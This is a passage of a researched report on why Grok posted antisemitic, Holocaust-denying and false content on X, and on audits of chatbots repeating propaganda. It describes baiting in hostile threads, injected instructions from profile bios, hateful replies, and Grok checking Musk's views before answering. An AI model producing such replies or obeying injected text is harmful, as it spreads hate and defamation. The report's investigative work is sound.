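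The test is good evidence that a sentence or two in the system prompt can change Grok's politics. It can't show what caused the Hitler replies, because the published prompts did not contain the hidden instructions and the survey questions were not asked in hostile threads.

According to the same analysis, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers on 15 July, and no comparable wave of Hitler posts seems to have followed. This is some evidence that the public instruction was not enough to cause the posts by itself. By then, however, xAI had released Grok 4 and announced a check for hate speech, so the conditions were different. The instruction may still have contributed on 8 July, since permission to be politically incorrect and an order to match the tone of a neo-Nazi's post could each make a hateful reply more likely.

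### Training data

Grok must have learned about Hitler, and probably the meme about Jewish surnames, from its training data. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that a model trained on hateful content can copy its style and substance. Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, noted that xAI trains Grok on posts from X. In June, Musk had also asked users for politically incorrect "facts" to use in training and received many falsehoods, although it's unclear whether any had reached the model by July.

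In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Messing thought a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to explain the posts. xAI had not yet published its explanation, so Messing was referring to the public prompt, which contained no instruction to copy the tone of a thread.

Musk's own comments are also hard to reconcile with xAI's statement, which puts all the blame on code outside the model. On 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant the wider difficulty of getting Grok's politics right, since the same post complained that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler.

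Training alone does not explain the timing well. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so they would not make Grok much more hateful on one particular day. This argument would be weaker if xAI had deployed a new version of the model as part of the improvement Musk announced on 4 July. Most likely, Grok learned hateful material in training, and something in its context led it to draw on that material.

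xAI states that no other service using its models was affected. If the same model was behaving normally elsewhere, that would be strong evidence against training as the main cause. But hateful replies in a private chat would be much less visible than those on X, so outsiders can't verify this.

### Deliberate baiting

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Some users were trying to manipulate it, including the neo-Nazi accounts that NPR describes and probably the person who asked about Hitler.

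Baiting is compatible with xAI's explanation, because people bait the bot by writing posts in a thread, and the old instructions told it to follow those posts. Baiting can explain which threads produced the worst replies, but not why it worked so well on 8 July, since people had been trying to provoke chatbots for years. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, because Twitter users had got it to praise Hitler. Messing thought Musk had a point but doubted that manipulation could account for all the pro-Nazi replies.

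### Hateful replies without a hateful prompt

Several news reports described some of the replies as unprompted. The Standard's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, for instance, said the bot inserted antisemitic comments into answers without prompting. Such replies are the most serious problem for xAI's explanation, which depends on hateful posts already being in the thread.

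"Unprompted" can mean two things here. A user may have asked a harmless question in a thread where somebody else had already posted something hateful. xAI's explanation predicts a hateful reply in that case, though it would seem to come from nowhere to anyone who saw only the question. Or the thread may have contained nothing hateful, in which case the content came from a search, the instructions or training.

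The best-known example, Grok's post about Hitler, is weaker evidence than it looks. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reported that Grok had begun to mention Steinberg unprompted in other posts, including this one. NPR's fuller account shows that the post answered a leading question from an antisemitic user, so the exchange was already hostile even if Grok may have brought up Steinberg's name without being asked.

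If Grok did mention Steinberg in threads unrelated to the account, the name is unlikely to have come from training, because the floods had happened only days earlier. It probably came from a search or other recent text in the model's input. That would still be contamination, but of a kind that xAI's detailed explanation leaves out.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about the records xAI holds:

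| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Old instructions and hostile threads | Hateful replies begin after 11 PM on 7 July, mostly in threads that were already hateful, and become rare when the three lines are removed |
| Public "politically incorrect" instruction | Hateful replies begin as soon as xAI adds it, and continue without the old instructions |
| Training | The same model writes similar replies in private chats and in harmless threads |
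| Baiting | Nearly all the replies follow leading questions, which also work on earlier versions of the bot |
| Search | The hateful claims appear in posts that Grok retrieved but not in the thread |

The simplest experiment would be to replay the same threads to Grok under four conditions: with both sets of instructions, with only the old ones, with only the public ones, and with neither. If Grok praised Hitler only when it had both, it would be a mistake to blame either change alone. Repeating the test with an earlier model would help measure how much training contributed.

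xAI is well placed to do this, since it has already run ablations and simulated the threads that caused trouble. It has not released those threads, the results or a log of what Grok read before each reply. Outsiders also know little about the training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* noted that xAI had published its prompts but no detailed documentation of its training data or of how it controls the model.

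xAI's explanation is probably right about many of the replies. It accounts for both the timing and the exchange under Torba's post, and no rival explanation accounts for both as well. It is less convincing as an explanation for all of the replies, given the reports of unprompted ones and Musk's remark about the model.

### Fixes and the check before posting

xAI announced its first fix on 8 July, less than an hour after the shutdown and four days before it published a cause. The company wrote that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) and Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, both quote.

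The wording suggests a check on each reply before it is posted. Unlike a filter on retrieved posts, such a check can catch hateful content whether it came from a thread, a search or training. Messing had recommended something similar, a separate model that detects and blocks hate speech. But xAI did not explain how its check works, what it counts as hate speech or whether it covers every language. The check is not among the fixes listed in the 12 July statement. Coded remarks would be the hardest to catch. The comment about Steinberg's surname contains no slur, so a filter would have to recognise the meme.

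xAI's later fixes addressed the cause it had identified. The company deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the system that had added them. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring systems and more pre-release checks. xAI already tested new models with the bot's prompt and tools before connecting them to X, but it is unclear from its statement whether the 7 July code change went through the same tests.

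xAI also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. That was less of a change than it sounds, because publishing prompts had been its response to an earlier incident in May, and the instructions it blamed in July had never appeared among them. Willison suggested making the public collection update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. This would help only if it included instructions that other software adds.

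The 6 July prompt had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and the new prompt extended this assumption to X users. It also told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search, and to avoid engaging with users who seemed to be trying to manipulate or provoke it. The instruction not to engage is a sensible response to baiting, although the model still has to detect the attempt.

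Before the bot returned to X on 12 July, Poland announced plans to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the day after the posts but did not connect her decision to them. xAI released Grok 4 that same day, as planned.

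### Later tests of Grok

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), the largest public collection of Grok's replies, covers March to early October 2025, including the July incident. It contains 182,707 threads, with about 1.1 million posts by Grok and its users. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people then read the flagged replies and found two common patterns. In some replies, a user had asked Grok to play a character, and in others Grok had copied a user's hostile or profane tone.

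The classifier found no "identity attacks", the category for abuse aimed at a group, although the collection spans 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data, so they treat 0.09% as a lower bound. They also sampled less in July, about 150 conversations every six hours, so the 16 hours of the incident would have contributed only around 400. The classifier may also have missed coded antisemitism. The collection is therefore better evidence that Grok mirrors tone than that it rarely attacks groups.

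After the fixes, the ADL tested six models, including Grok, in more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025, according to JNS. It published the results on 28 January 2026 as an "AI Index" with 37 sub-categories (ADL, 2026). Human and AI evaluators assessed how well each model detected and countered antisemitic and extremist content. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80, Tom's Guide reported.

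The low score shows that Grok was still bad at challenging hateful material several weeks after xAI said it had fixed the July problem. A model can lose points for failing to rebut a claim it would never make, so the score does not mean that Grok was still praising Hitler. The index also covers anti-Zionist content, and people disagree about how much of that is antisemitic. The index tested Grok in chats rather than in threads on X, so it did not test the failure that xAI said it had fixed.

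In July 2026, the ADL compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian. The test covered 800 replies from four platforms, including Grok (Кенер, 2026, *Чат-боты с ИИ не могут выявить антисемитизм на фарси* ["AI chatbots cannot detect antisemitism in Persian"]). Every chatbot was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. Safeguards that work in English may therefore fail in other languages, which matters for a bot that replies in the language of the post.

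In August 2026, more than a year after the incident, IBTimes UK reported that users had exploited a loophole involving their profile bios to make Grok post offensive messages, including one that attacked Musk. An insult to one person isn't necessarily hate speech, so the check announced in July 2025 may not have been designed to stop it. But the loophole shows that text written by users could still control Grok's public replies, through a part of X that few people would think of as a source.

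In a reply from November 2026, by contrast, Grok criticised Musk for associating with a person whom Landymore (2026) describes as a Nazi in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*. One reply is not enough to show how Grok usually behaves, and neither of the ADL's tests measured how it responds when someone tags it in a hostile thread.

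## Other incidents, sorted by how the content got in

Five days after Grok praised Hitler on X, users found that its newest version was giving its surname as "Hitler". xAI blamed the first failure on old instructions and hostile threads and the second on a search, so the second needs a different remedy.

### A surname found by search

On 13 July 2025, Riley Goodside posted a screenshot in which Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, answered with only its surname, "Hitler" (Tech Edition, *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler*, 2025). Tech Issues Today (2025) quotes another user who wrote that people had replicated the answer repeatedly.

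xAI explained two days later that Grok has no surname, so it had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reproduces the statement.

The meme had started with Grok's own replies of 8 July. People shared screenshots and joked about the name, and journalists wrote about it. When somebody asked Grok 4 for its surname, the search returned text about those replies, and the model treated it as information about itself. The new answer led to more screenshots and articles, which gave later searches more text connecting Grok with Hitler. An assistant's output can therefore become its own source through other people's posts about it, even if the assistant's own posts never appear in the search results.

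Deleting the original replies could not break this loop. Filtering out extremist accounts would not have helped much either, since a newspaper article condemning the replies connected the two names as well as a neo-Nazi's post did. The question also falls into an unusual data void, because there is no correct surname to publish.

xAI's explanation is very likely right. Grok 4 came out the day after the MechaHitler posts, so its training is unlikely to have included the reaction to them, and some users had guessed the same cause before xAI confirmed it. What is missing is a record of the search. Goodside's screenshot contained only the surname, and Willison complained about a different answer from Grok 4 Heavy that outsiders could not tell how it had been produced.

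In the new system prompt, xAI told Grok to distrust outside sources about itself, avoid searching for them, and "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". xAI later added "even when asked". This should stop the surname answer, but read literally, it would also keep Grok from looking up its own behaviour, including what it did on 8 July. The instruction also covers only information about Grok, so if Grok spread a false story about someone else, a later search could still return people's posts about that story.

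### Searches for Musk's views

xAI's statement of 15 July covered a second problem. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanding a one-word answer. The visible record of Grok's reasoning included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of X limited to posts from Musk's account. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

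The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in a Grok answer about the same conflict concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Users and reporters found that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

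Grok's behaviour varied from run to run and with the wording of the question. When another user asked the same question and requested a one-word answer, Grok searched X for its own earlier posts, found none on the subject, searched the web for its past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

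None of this content was extremist, but it matters here because the query itself gave one account too much weight. A search limited to a single account can't return anyone else's posts, however the results are ranked. If that account had posted an extremist claim on the subject, the model would have read it with little to contradict it.

Grok certainly ran the searches, because its reasoning record lists them, but the reason it ran them is less certain. Its system prompt did not mention Musk, and told it to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 13 July xAI promised to fix the underlying model.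 Two days later, xAI announced an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

### Holocaust denial in a French thread

On Monday 17 November 2025, Grok wrote in a French reply on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed to disinfect against typhus and that the traces of cyanide found there were too small for repeated killings. Both claims are false, and Holocaust deniers have used them for decades. The Nazis used the pesticide Zyklon B to murder prisoners in the gas chambers, and more than a million people, most of them Jews, died at Auschwitz-Birkenau. The reply was still online on Wednesday evening, with a million views, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

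Some reports at the time placed the reply under a post by a Holocaust denier, which would make it a case of the thread route, but the main documents don't confirm this. LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a statement by the two French campaign groups that filed a complaint, says only that Grok was answering a user, and Justice Info's report does not describe the thread. Even a denier's post directly above the reply would not prove contamination, because Grok could have supplied the arguments about typhus and cyanide itself. Someone would need to check whether the post contained them.

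The groups argued more broadly that false and dangerous replies were predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and conspiracy theories, and X barely moderates them. This could be true whether the claims reached Grok through training, a search or the thread, so it doesn't help identify the route.

The official response was unusually strong because Holocaust denial is a crime in France. The Paris prosecutor's office added the reply to an existing investigation of X and said it would analyse how the AI works. LDH and SOS Racisme reported the reply to Pharos, the police platform for illegal online content, and to Arcom, the media regulator. The Auschwitz Memorial drew attention to the exchange on X, and Jamaica Gleaner's *France moves against Musk's Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims* (2025) reported that the government was also taking action.

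In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from Europol, the European police agency, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. By then the investigation also covered sexual deepfakes. Turki (2026), in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, reports that Musk did not attend a voluntary interview on 20 April. The company denied any wrongdoing and called the searches "politicized". Neither statement explains the reply. Grok later posted that the reply had been wrong.

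The attribution to a thread is therefore weak. A single hostile post may also not have been enough, because the models that Metales and colleagues tested were good at resisting claims that contradicted well-known facts. Weaker safeguards in French, or a tendency learned in training, may have contributed. The prosecutors are better placed than most to find out, if they can obtain the text that Grok read before it answered.

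#### Text from user profiles

The origin of the text is much clearer in an August 2026 incident, when users exploited their profile bios to make Grok repeat a baseless accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call to assassinate him. Grok attributed this to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The text in the profiles matched the posts, which supports that explanation. A slogan against a minority could have reached Grok's replies in the same way.

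### Jokes and rumours as headlines

X also uses Grok to write news summaries, which people see without asking a question. On 4 April 2024, the first day of a redesigned Explore page, X promoted the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles". Iran had not attacked, although an Israeli strike on Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week had made retaliation seem plausible.

Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) gives the most detailed account. Its reporters watched the topic trend and saw many paying accounts post the same text, alongside an unverified video of explosions. They inferred that X's software had mistaken the burst of posts for a news event and that Grok had then written it up. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) instead traces the headline to users' speculation about a possible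 attack. Neither outlet had a record of what Grok read. If Mashable is right, the copied posts made the topic trend and then supplied the text for Grok to summarise.

Twitter had hired human editors to write such summaries in 2020, and Musk laid them off after buying the company in 2022. Grok replaced them, and X warned readers in small print that it "can make mistakes" and that they should verify its output. Grok's headlines looked like news reports from X, whereas Google's box of tweets in 2017 at least presented strangers' claims as tweets.

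Other summaries came from jokes. During the solar eclipse of April 2024, people on X joked about the sun disappearing, and Grok reported that the sun's "odd behavior" had surprised experts. After an earthquake in New York, Grok treated as fact a joke that the mayor would send police into the subway to shoot the earthquake. When the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten shots in a game, fans wrote that he was "throwing bricks", slang for missing badly. Grok reported that Thompson had thrown bricks at houses in Sacramento, and added broken windows and an official investigation, neither of which was in the joke. The story reached fifth place on X's trending list.

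Misreading is easy to infer in these cases because the jokes are still recognisable in the headlines. The same is true of a false headline that Kamala Harris had been shot, which appeared after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) suggests that Grok misunderstood sarcastic posts about Joe Biden earlier confusing Harris's name with Trump's.

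All of these headlines were plain errors and contained no hatred of a group. The Decoder also describes Grok's answer about "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that falsely accuses prominent Democrats of running a child abuse ring. Grok wrote that there was no concrete evidence but mentioned "strange coincidences". This answer is closer to extremist material, but the wording could have come from training as easily as from posts.

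### False claims after attacks in 2025

Errors about an attack do more damage, because they can lead people to blame an innocent person. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities released his name. Grok eventually posted that the identification was wrong, but the misidentified person's name and face were already circulating on X.

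One rumour falsely identified a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto as the suspected killer and a registered Democrat from Utah. When users asked Grok whether it was true, Grok confirmed it and credited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", according to a NewsGuard report preserved in the AI Incident Database. None of those outlets had reported this. Grok may have picked up their names from posts spreading the rumour, or added them itself.

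Grok also called an authentic video of the shooting a "meme edit" and wrote that Kirk was fine, as NDTV's *AI chatbots fuel confusion following Charlie Kirk's killing* reports. The rumour about the banker was partisan and defamatory, and the remark about the video was wrong, but neither was extremist.

Grok's errors about the attack on a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025 are harder to classify. Gunmen killed 15 people, and a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Grok repeatedly misidentified him, sometimes as "Edward Crabtree", a name from a false story. It also described the video of him taking the gun as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*.

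Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that Grok attributed the Crabtree name to a site called The Daily, which seemed to be AI-generated and had been registered on the day of the attack. Grok's account of its own sources is weak evidence by itself, but AAP's fact-checkers also found that a site set up that day had published the story. When Information Age asked xAI how the errors had happened, it received the reply "Legacy Media Lies", which appeared to be automatic.

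This is the closest real incident to the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues, but the false story spread much faster than the planted pages did, reaching Grok almost at once. A likely reason is that people repeated the name on X, but no public record shows whether Grok read the page, posts about it or both.

Startup Daily described the episode as a closed loop of AI misinformation, since one AI had apparently written the false claim and another repeated it. X users then prompted Grok for the Crabtree answer and used it to contradict viral posts about al Ahmed. In the surname loop, by contrast, Grok was the original source of the content and was also misled by searching for it. In the Bondi case, users posted Grok's answer back into the public discussion, where a later search could find it.

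Giving a hero the wrong name is not extremist in itself, though people hostile to Muslims or immigrants might welcome the change. A second falsehood is much closer to extremist content. Grok claimed that one of the victims had staged his injuries, according to researchers cited in The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Calling a person wounded in an attack on Jews an actor denies violence against a group, which is part of the working definition, and follows the "crisis actor" pattern of earlier shootings. If Grok took the claim from posts, this was contamination. That route is unproven, but the claim about this victim cannot have come from training, because the attack had only just happened.

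### Causes other than retrieval

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The claim is false and popular with white supremacists. It probably reached Grok's replies through the system prompt rather than through live posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. That fits the behaviour well, because the system prompt is present in every conversation, whereas a search about some other subject would rarely return posts about South Africa.

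xAI published the prompt, promised constant monitoring and added controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. None of these measures concerned search. In February, an xAI engineer had also told the chatbot to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. An operator's instruction can therefore distort answers by keeping sources out as well as by adding claims.

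xAI gave the same explanation for another reply in May, in which Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed by the Nazis, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The explanation is less convincing here, because it isn't obvious why a change that made Grok write about South Africa would also make it cast doubt on the Holocaust. Grok also posted Holocaust denial in French six months after xAI had announced its remedies. The two Holocaust replies may have had separate causes, or they may have shared one that xAI did not find in May.

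Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users provoked into praising Hitler in 2016, is the best-known case of baiting. Microsoft took it down and apologised. Michigan Public groups Tay with Grok as a bot that seemed to take in information in real time, which an expert it interviewed considered riskier. But users sent Tay the hateful material directly. Tay did not find it through search, so better ranking would not have prevented the problem.

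Grok had a similar failure in March 2026, when users asked it for "vulgar" posts about football clubs. It falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them, and abused the city, according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Sky News also found posts that attacked Islam and Hinduism in racist terms. Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough* reports that an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told a parliamentary committee that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating. The users had openly asked for abuse, so their requests are enough to explain the tone. The false claim about Hillsborough is decades old and could easily have come from training.

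### Incidents outside Grok

Other assistants have repeated false claims from the web, including after the same attacks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* lists Perplexity and Grok among the chatbots that reportedly said Kirk was alive after the shooting. It also lists a Google AI Overview, a summary above the search results, that allegedly said Kirk was on a Ukrainian website's list of enemies. That claim echoed pro-Kremlin narratives, so it resembles state propaganda more than extremist content.

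Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated the misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published its corrections, so filling a data void with reliable material does not guarantee that an assistant will use it.

An assistant can also fail by leaving out real news. PolitiFact's *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information* reported that users complained in 2024 that Meta's assistant would not discuss the attempt to kill Trump, or called it a "fictional event". Such an assistant would be less likely to repeat a rumour about the gunman, but it would not help someone who wanted to know whether the shooting had happened.

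These are all factual errors. Well-documented cases in which another major assistant praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust because of a retrieved post are much harder to find. Safer design probably explains part of the difference. Claude scored far higher than Grok in the ADL's 2025 chat tests, where live posts were not the main issue. Grok's greater exposure to such posts probably explains another part. It cites X far more than any other source, and no other major assistant answers so many questions in threads where other people are arguing.

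Visibility must also account for some of it, though nobody can say how much. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users tagged Grok 353 times about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, and it replied 312 times. DFRLab could count those replies for *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) because they were public. If people had asked ChatGPT about the video in private, outsiders would have seen only the answers that users chose to share. A hateful answer in a private chat can also go unreported if the recipient agrees with it.

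Meta's test of its assistant on Threads may allow a fairer comparison with Grok. If people come to use the assistant in hostile threads as widely as they use Grok, and it still produces few hateful replies, low visibility will no longer be a good explanation for Meta's better record.

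## How often assistants repeat propaganda they retrieve

Researchers audit deployed assistants by asking them a fixed set of questions and classifying the replies to measure how often the assistants fail. There seems to be no public audit of how often assistants repeat extremist claims from retrieved posts. The nearest evidence comes from counts of the sites that assistants cite and from audits that test assistants on state propaganda, which found failure rates from 5% to about a third.

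### Posts and extremist sites as sources

In March 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai put 120 questions in Chinese and English to ten AI search products. The questions were about products, technical details, news and opinions. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,211 citations in the answers. Reddit was the most cited site on both Grok and Google's AI search. For each product, between six and ten of the ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish.

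Grok cited 52 sources per question on average. In *ShareChat*, whose Grok conversations date from December 2024 to October 2025, most conversations cited fewer than five, and X was cited far more than any other site. Differences in the questions may explain part of this contrast, and Grok's search has probably changed. If Grok now reads more sources, a single hostile post makes up less of the context, but more posts could enter it.

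Neither study recorded whether the cited posts were extremist, and credibility ratings are little help in judging individual posts. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the credibility of the sources cited in Google's AI summaries with that of the links on the first page of results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries' sources averaged 0.73 and the links 0.61. But the ratings apply to whole websites, and many of the unrated sources were social networks, which were also among the most cited.

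The closest thing to a count of extremist sources is for Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and to several anti-immigration, antisemitic or anti-Muslim sites, including unz.com (227 citations) and vdare.com (107). Grokipedia gave no warning about their reliability. It also cited X about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia did, and 1,050 of its citations led to conversations with Grok. These figures cover encyclopedia articles rather than answers to users' questions, and they are counted by website, so an extremist's post on X would appear only as a citation of X.

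Other tests of extremism don't cover retrieval. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes Elevate, a benchmark the Christchurch Call Foundation used to test how 11 chatbots respond to people who bring them a grievance. In Elevate, as in the ADL's tests of Grok for antisemitism, the difficult material comes from the user.

### State propaganda audits in 2026

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots with web access. They chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question about whether something had happened and a leading question about why it had happened. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

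NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began by correcting the claim, assessed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted them as failures. For example, Meta's assistant attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did the assistant add that it could find no official confirmation.

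NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the false claim. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. So some people who get a false answer from a chatbot would have found the same claim by searching.

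A July 2026 audit by Demos, a British think tank, used more extreme claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This organisation poses as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the United States have imposed sanctions on it. Demos wrote prompts in three languages about 50 of its narratives, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models, according to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, who co-wrote the report. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, gives the results:

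- 16.6% of answers endorsed the propaganda, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate;
- 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions;
- 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product. These are reasonable objections to using 16.6% as a rate for what the public sees.

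NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In September, NewsGuard examined 168 chatbot answers about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited a site that looked like a local newspaper but had political backers, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The election findings measure poor labelling, since an article on a partisan site can be accurate.

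### The Pravda network: 33% or 5%

The best-known disagreement is about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. By NewsGuard's count, quoted in Price (2025), 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked directly to false Pravda stories. Most of the answers that repeated false claims therefore had no such link, and those claims may have come from another site or from training.

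On 22 April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Those averages hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 answers (27% of its total), Grok in six, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none. An audit that counted only Pravda links would have found no problem with Gemini, even though it supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

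*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a third audit, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. ISD asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages and collected 300 answers. About 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, but only two links in the audit led to Pravda sites. ISD did not measure how often the answers were false.

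### Why the rates differ

The definition of failure alone can change a rate several times over. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers give four different results:

| What counts as a failure | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a Pravda site in support of a false claim | 4 | 1% |
| Supporting a false claim, whatever the source | 21 | 5% |
| Citing a Pravda site for any reason | 34 | 8% |
| Either supporting a false claim or citing a Pravda site | up to 51 | up to 12% |

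A reader who wants to check a debunking needs to know where the claim came from, but a bare link can make a propaganda site look like an ordinary source. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a falsehood, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all 30 answers as failures, or all 30 as successes, would be misleading.

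NewsGuard has counted some answers with warnings as failures. In its June 2024 audit of Russian disinformation, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*. NewsGuard's rate of 32% includes both groups. Excluding the answers with disclaimers would lower it to 27%, so counting them explains only a small part of the gap between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues.

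The choice of questions probably explains more. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. All 34 Pravda citations came from the ten narrower questions, five of which the researchers took from NewsGuard's report. Narrow questions alone would have produced a higher rate.

Publicity may also have lowered the rate. NewsGuard's March report drew attention to its examples, and articles debunking them could have filled the data voids before Alyukov and colleagues ran their test in April. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), a researcher found that by November ChatGPT and Copilot were dismissing two of the claims and linking to fact-checkers. Companies also fix individual answers. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI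 summaries had failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them. Audit questions are therefore of limited use once they are public.

In ISD's audit, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those ISD called malicious, such as a request for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. An assistant that searches for what such a user requested is likely to find propaganda, even if it ranks sources no worse than usual. Grok, however, cited about as many Russian sources for each type of question. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that the user's framing had only a minor influence on the credibility of sources.

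NewsGuard's regular audits also combine neutral, leading and malicious prompts. The average result depends on the mix NewsGuard chose, and nobody knows how common each type of prompt is among real users.

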